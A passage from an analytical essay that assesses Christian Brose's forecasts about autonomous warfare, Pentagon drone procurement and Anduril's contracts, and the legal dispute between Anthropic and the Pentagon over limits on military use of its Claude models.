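This cost comparison leaves out the damage the drone could do. If it has a 10 per cent chance of destroying a $300 million radar aircraft, the expected loss is $30 million, so a $4 million missile is worth firing. The bigger problem is that these missiles are scarce, and the defender may need that one an hour later against a ballistic missile, which a small interceptor could not stop. Small interceptors also have a short range, so protecting a region takes many launch sites, each with its own sensors and crew. A second shot is possible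 only if the first leaves enough time.

Brose would rather start with jamming, which uses up no ammunition, and shoot only at what gets through. He told Douthat that his company's jammer had done "remarkably well" at protecting American bases during Epic Fury. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and no one outside the company has published results that support it.

### Brose on finicky machines and automated killing

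Brose acknowledged to Douthat that autonomous systems are "by nature very finicky", because a machine perceives a new environment differently and needs some retraining for it. He said that no company had sent anything to Ukraine that worked perfectly from the start, and that whatever did work might fail a week or a month later. This is close to the objection that trials on a test range cannot establish how a machine will perform against an enemy who adapts. His answer is to keep testing and rebuilding. He told the audience in June that the lesson from Ukraine was how quickly the Ukrainians learned and built again, and that no single piece of technology there stood out for him.

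Brose was more willing to let machines kill than his phrase "human command, machine control" might suggest. He pointed out that Pentagon policy does not forbid the military to automate the kill chain or build a lethal autonomous weapon. He would set a far higher standard for a machine that seeks out targets to attack than for one that shoots down incoming missiles, because people are too slow to stop the missiles themselves. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he wanted a person to decide whether an object is a legitimate target and whether to use force against it, but he thought most of the rest could be automatic.

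But those two decisions bring back the queue from the invented case of the twenty ships. Approving one general rule avoids the queue, but it lets software make the first decision, which Brose wanted to leave to a person. His solution is a declared war zone, where commanders warn civilians to stay away and then delegate more to software. That could work on an empty stretch of ocean, but it is much less convincing for a busy shipping lane such as the Strait of Hormuz, or for Ukrainian towns near the front where people still live.

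Douthat asked whether the person approving strikes might become a rubber stamp, too junior to overrule the software. Brose replied that it depended on the context and that he could "absolutely" imagine the United States using lethal autonomous weapons inside such zones. He did not explain how to make human approval meaningful outside them. McAuliffe fears that the advantages of autonomous drones will entirely displace human judgement about proportionate force and the protection of civilians.

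### Do machines replace soldiers?

Ferguson, a US Army major and doctoral student in history, thinks the hope of fighting with machines instead of people is an old illusion. In peacetime, people expect new weapons to make war quick and cheap. Then the enemy acquires them too, or finds countermeasures, and the expected advantage disappears. In a war for national survival, both sides escalate and need vast reserves of people to hold defences or attack. After 1945 American newspapers wrote about "push-button warfare", but within a few years American soldiers were in frozen foxholes in Korea. In 2017 a British analyst predicted that the United States would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025. Ferguson objects to governments letting their armies shrink because they expect drones to make up the difference, though he doesn't call drones useless.

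The war in Ukraine supports much of this. Both sides have many drones, yet Russian casualties have passed 1.5 million. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* cites commanders who say that up to 70 per cent of Russian casualties now die. Ferguson predicted that killing people would remain the objective in a war of smart machines, and Ukraine's defence ministry presents its drone strikes as a way to deplete Russian manpower.

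Heavy losses don't show that the side with more people wins, though. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how Ukraine, which is outnumbered, increasingly holds its front line with machines, and Brose believes the country could not have lasted four years without its drones. The two men disagree less about the need for infantry than it seems. When Douthat asked whether robots might make foot soldiers obsolete, Brose doubted that machines could hold captured ground by themselves, calling it "not a bet that I would make at the moment".

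### Verdicts on the first six forecasts

1. Large crewed systems will not survive: not borne out. Crewed aircraft bombed Iran and went on doing so after losses. Brose himself now says that the war in Ukraine has not made tanks, F-35s or aircraft carriers obsolete, and he puts Russia's tank losses down largely to bad planning. His milder view, that such systems will fail close to a well-armed opponent, is untested.
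2. Hiding becomes far harder: partly borne out. Brose describes the Ukrainian front as a contest between hiders and finders in which even artillery became a risky bet. But Iran was still launching drones after three months of American and Israeli bombing, so small weapons and their workshops can evidently stay out of sight. The claim about stealth remains open. The F-15E is not a stealth aircraft, and stealth aircraft prove little by flying over a country whose air defences are already in ruins.
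3. Mass returns through expendable systems: borne out, and more clearly than any of the others. So far the machines have been better at staving off defeat than at winning. They kept both Ukraine and Iran in the fight against stronger enemies.
4. Central communications will not survive, and machines will process their own data: partly borne out. Jamming has moved some of the guidance onto the drones. Yet Ukrainian units still record their strikes in DELTA, a shared combat system that has gone on working through years of war.
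5. One person will command many machines: not borne out so far. Drones in Ukraine mostly have a pilot each.
6. Intelligent systems will radically shorten the time from finding a target to attacking it: untested. A small attack drone can complete the kill chain in moments, because the pilot who spots a soldier on the screen can fly straight at him. That speed comes from putting the camera and the explosive on one cheap machine, and it needs no AI. To measure what AI adds, someone would have to time similar strikes with and without it.

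These verdicts may not apply to a war with China. Brose said in June that Iran "isn't even close to what China would present", and Iran had nothing like China's means of attacking satellites or distant ships. In Ukraine, most of the killing happens on land, within a short drone flight of the pilot. The closest parallel to Taiwan is the Strait of Hormuz, where cheap weapons on a hostile coast stopped traffic that a much stronger navy wanted to keep moving. But Iran only had to frighten tanker owners to close the strait, while Taiwan's defenders would have to sink a fleet whose commanders expected to lose ships and had orders to keep going.

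## Pentagon policy, Anduril and the book's influence

Senior officers have recommended *The Kill Chain*, and the Pentagon has since begun to buy some of what Brose asked for. The book's effect on policy is hard to determine, because others held these ideas before Brose and the war in Ukraine gave officials other reasons to act on them.

### Who read and cited the book

An early citation of Brose's book came from General Charles Q. Brown Jr., who became Air Force chief of staff in August 2020, four months after the book came out. *Accelerate Change or Lose*, his short paper on how the service had to change, warned that American advantages in war were eroding. Its first footnote listed Brose's book among three recent publications that gave the same warning. The other two were one by Senators Jim Inhofe and Jack Reed and one by former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy.

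Some of Brown's remedies resemble Brose's, although Brown cited the book only for its warning. He wanted the Air Force to stop arguing about platforms and ask which capabilities would complete a mission, and he was ready to cancel programmes that had become unaffordable or would arrive too late.

JoAnne Bass, then the highest-ranking enlisted member of the Air Force, put the book on her reading list. Brown left it off his and picked other books about China, according to the version of both lists that the Air & Space Forces Association published. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommends it on the *Modern Defense Studies* page of his official library as "a call to transform how America prepares for and fights future wars". An officer can recommend the book without acting on it, for instance by cancelling aircraft.

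In February 2020, two months before the book was published, Brose told a House task force that more than a hundred American start-ups in other industries had reached a value of $1 billion since the Cold War, but only two had done so in national security, SpaceX and Palantir. He advised Congress to hold regular contests, pick winners and buy more from them.

By the Congress of 2023–24, Brose was blunter, dismissing much of the Pentagon's new innovation effort as "theater" and saying that less than 1 per cent of the defence budget would buy cheap weapons in large numbers. In December 2024, he told the House committee on China that war games suggested American forces would run out of critical missiles in less than a week (Brose, 2024, *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*). He pointed out that the committee had overseen some of those games, so part of this evidence was not new to its members.

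### What the Pentagon has bought

Replicator was the official program closest to Brose's advice. In August 2023 the Biden administration's Pentagon promised to field "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. When the deadline came, current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds. MeriTalk reported more favorably that the Pentagon had also put thousands more on contract. The two accounts are compatible, since the Pentagon had become willing to order cheap machines in bulk but had not managed to get them built and delivered on time.

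Responsible Statecraft summarised the Wall Street Journal's reporting on what went wrong. Officials had selected some systems that were unfinished or existed only as a concept. Others were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in the numbers required. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many different drones and attack with them. This counts against Brose's forecast that one person will control many machines, because without such software each drone needs roughly its own pilot.

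The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had since moved the whole Replicator portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already given the resources of Replicator's second phase, which dealt with shooting down enemy drones, to a separate task force in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative*.

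Anduril's Fury is its version of the Air Force's uncrewed wingman, a robotic jet that flies alongside crewed fighters and is larger than what most people picture as a drone. In his 2024 testimony, Brose said that the company had chosen a commercial engine, simplified the landing gear and used ordinary mechanical fasteners so that people without aerospace training could assemble it. The Air Force had picked Anduril for the programme by then and gave it a further contract in 2026, but the company was only starting production that April. Nobody yet knows whether the aircraft will be cheap enough to lose. It also supports crewed fighters and may well keep them in service longer, which is quite different from the future Brose described in 2020.

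The Army's new network, Next Generation Command and Control, is closer to the book's central argument. It is meant to put sensors, weapons and applications from across the force on one shared data foundation. Ceder (2026) reports in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* that the Army gave Anduril a contract on 30 September 2026 worth up to $1.8 billion over five years. The company had built a prototype for one division. In a May exercise, it ran the system on more than 160 computers and 2,500 devices under simulated cyber and electronic attack. After a larger exercise in July, the Army declared the system ready to expand.

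The next user is I Corps, which commands troops across the Indo-Pacific. Its units may be thousands of miles apart, and their connections may fail or slow down. That will be a harder test than the exercises, in which the Army chose the attacks.

The Army has committed $162.8 million, about 9 per cent of the contract's maximum value, and the rest depends on options it may never exercise. If it exercises them all, its most ambitious attempt at a faster kill chain will cost an average of $360 million a year. That is about half the annual cost of one familiar long-range cruise missile, the JASSM-ER, which Brose put at $710 million for 525 missiles at $1.35 million each. It is also less than a hundredth of the nearly $40 billion a year that Brose wanted to set aside for his contests.

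### Did the book cause any of this?

Most of the book's ideas were circulating long before 2020. Andrew Marshall had described faster kill chains in 1993. Sakata adds that from 1999 Marshall's office ran war games about a future conflict with an equal opponent, which the players took to be China, and that Donald Rumsfeld had begun to push for reform when the attacks of September 2001 redirected the Pentagon. In a review for the Modern War Institute, Justin Lynch traces the ideas to Soviet theorists of the 1970s.

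The Army's network can't simply be credited to the book, given the timing. A month after the book appeared, Brose told a Brookings audience that linking forces across land, sea, air and space was already the Pentagon's "reigning priority". Brose had also borrowed "human command, machine control" from Clark and Patt, and he told Clark that the book had Clark's "fingerprints and influence all over it".

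Brose may have had more influence before he wrote the book than through it. While officials were drafting the 2018 National Defense Strategy, Brose used his Senate post to argue for putting competition with China and Russia first, according to Sakata. Brown cites that strategy in the main text of his paper and the book in a footnote.

Russia then invaded Ukraine, and Replicator followed 18 months later, when anyone could watch cheap drones destroying tanks. Officials who had not read Brose, or had read him and not been persuaded, could now see his argument demonstrated daily. Brose relies heavily on Ukraine in his testimony after 2022, which suggests that he found it more persuasive than secret war games.

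Private money also let Anduril develop products before the Pentagon had written requirements for them, so those products were available to officials who wanted to buy something new. The effect of political connections is harder to judge. They may help decide which company wins a contract, but loyalty to one party doesn't explain the general direction of policy well, since Biden's officials launched Replicator and Trump's continued its portfolio under a new name.

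Proof that the book caused a programme would require an official who changed a decision after reading it, or a planning document that relied on it. Brown's footnote comes closest but falls well short. The book probably made a modest contribution by giving people who already agreed with Brose a readable case to pass on. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, said at Brookings that she wanted people outside defence circles to read it for that reason.

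### What Brose stands to gain

In January 2025 Anduril promoted Brose to president and chief strategy officer. He shares the title of president with Matthew Steckman, who runs the company's internal operations. GovConWire's *Christian Brose, Matthew Steckman Named to C-Level Roles at Anduril* lists business development and government relations among Brose's responsibilities. Persuading governments to buy Anduril's products is therefore part of his job, and his public arguments also serve the company's commercial interests. He has not hidden this, and the House Armed Services Committee recorded him as an Anduril executive when he testified.

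In his 2024 statement to Congress, Brose discussed both national policy and Anduril's own business. He said the country needed weapons in far greater quantities, then described Arsenal-1, a factory of up to 5 million square feet with more than 1,500 workers, able to produce tens of thousands of autonomous vehicles and weapons a year. Anduril, which chose Ohio as the site, expected to invest hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money. The investment is a bet on Brose's forecast, and it leaves Anduril heavily dependent on continued Pentagon purchases.

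Brose responds to the suspicion that he wants to get rid of older weapons to benefit his employer by saying that the United States and its allies "still need exquisite military systems, but they alone are insufficient". He had said much the same about aircraft carriers in 2020, so he did not invent this position to defend himself. He still has a conflict of interest, because Anduril benefits if the Pentagon buys cheap weapons in addition to expensive ones, and this version of the plan antagonizes fewer rival firms. It also leaves open what to cut. In 2020 he expected the change to happen on a flat or shrinking budget, so new weapons would have to displace something.

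Brose's argument about profit deserves a hearing even though it suits him. He complained to Clark that the government would rather pay $1 billion for a product on which the maker earns 2.5 per cent than $400 million for one on which it earns 20 per cent. The second deal would earn the company $80 million instead of $25 million and save the taxpayer $600 million. His arithmetic is right, but the deal is only good if the cheaper product does the job, and the buyer has to establish that without relying on the seller.

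Software raises a similar problem. Brose agreed in the same conversation that the Pentagon had too often let contractors lock it into proprietary "black boxes", and said the government should define the interfaces through which different companies' systems connect. The Army is now building its network using Lattice, Anduril's proprietary operating system. The company says the shared data layer will let the Army add new equipment without rebuilding everything, and Palantir and two other firms have also worked on it. The Army can replace Anduril later if it controls the interfaces; otherwise it will depend on Anduril as it did on earlier contractors.

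### Could yearly contests fix the incentives?

Hammes thought no solution could succeed without new incentives for Congress, and he found none in the book. Brose relies mainly on his proposed yearly contests to solve a problem such as protecting forward bases from a mass missile attack. Pentagon leaders would accept any kind of solution, and the losers could try again the following year.

This could change how companies behave if the contracts are big enough. Suppose a firm spends $50 million of its own money on a prototype, has a one in five chance of winning, and would earn 10 per cent profit on the contract. Its expected profit, before subtracting the prototype, is 2 per cent of the contract's value, so it breaks even on average only if the contract is worth at least $2.5 billion. A $100 million contract gives an expected profit of only $2 million, and a sensible firm would not compete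 for it. Brose's $40 billion could pay for sixteen of the larger contracts.

Karlin doubted that the money would appear. She told the Brookings audience that she had worked with special funds of this kind and that they usually ended up as "a really, really small pot". Towards the end of the Obama administration, she had considered it a great success to move perhaps 2 per cent of the budget in the right direction. She thought the change would come only from civilian leaders willing to give blunt orders about where to invest and where to stop.

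Replicator offers some support for the other half of Brose's idea, judging entries by results. A contest that required a working machine would have excluded products that existed only on paper. It might not have produced the missing control software, but it would have exposed the gap before the Pentagon ordered the drones. Brose concedes that contests suit some purchases better than others, since nobody can build a new aircraft carrier every year for a contest.

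Hammes's objection still applies to Congress. Members can still refuse to fund the winner and keep funding the loser if it employs their voters. Brose would bring back earmarks, spending that individual members direct to particular projects, as long as the public can see who asked for them. He recalls that the Predator drone began as an earmark because the Air Force did not want it. But a member can just as easily use an earmark to keep funding an old aircraft.

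Brose's book also suggested placing new production in the districts that would lose the old. Senators seem to respond to this. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, one of them looked forward to drone designs from Oklahoma and California and components from New Hampshire and Florida. Brose, however, told Congress that Anduril recognised the political benefit of spreading work around the country but would concentrate as much as it could under one roof, because that makes production faster and more flexible. He may be right about manufacturing, but his company is passing up the method his book recommends for winning over Congress.

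Lynch had a more basic doubt about whether leaders would run a demanding contest every year. Brose says they already have the authority to buy new technology quickly and don't use it, yet he declines to blame them.

### The Anthropic dispute and the eighth forecast

Brose predicted that if the American transition failed, ethical opposition from campaigners against killer robots would probably not be the reason. The hardest test of this prediction so far came from a supplier, Anthropic. The Pentagon began using the company's Claude AI models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

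Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute using a later court opinion. Anthropic loosened its terms for national-security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. The company refused. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally named it a supply-chain risk. His department then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

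The government holds that elected and appointed leaders decide how the military fights. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports a statement by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A commander can't easily plan around a tool whose maker may object to the mission. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports Anthropic's argument that the government is punishing it for disagreeing, and that every federal contractor with unpopular views is at risk. The military says that humans made the final decisions in Iran, so the dispute seems to be less about its actions there than about who may limit what it does next.

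The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, and called the government's record "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

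On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood then.

Forecast 8 has held up so far, though strictly it applies only if the transition fails, which hasn't happened. Replicator fell short because of unreliable machines, high costs and missing software. When an ethical objection did arise, the Pentagon dropped the supplier rather than change its policy.

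Brose misjudged one thing when he told Congress in 2020 that technologists avoided defence work because they doubted it would pay, and that better incentives would bring them in. Anthropic was already doing paid work for the Pentagon and gave up the business over two conditions it had set. A court victory for Anthropic would strengthen companies that want to set such conditions, but the Pentagon could presumably still buy from a competitor that sets none.
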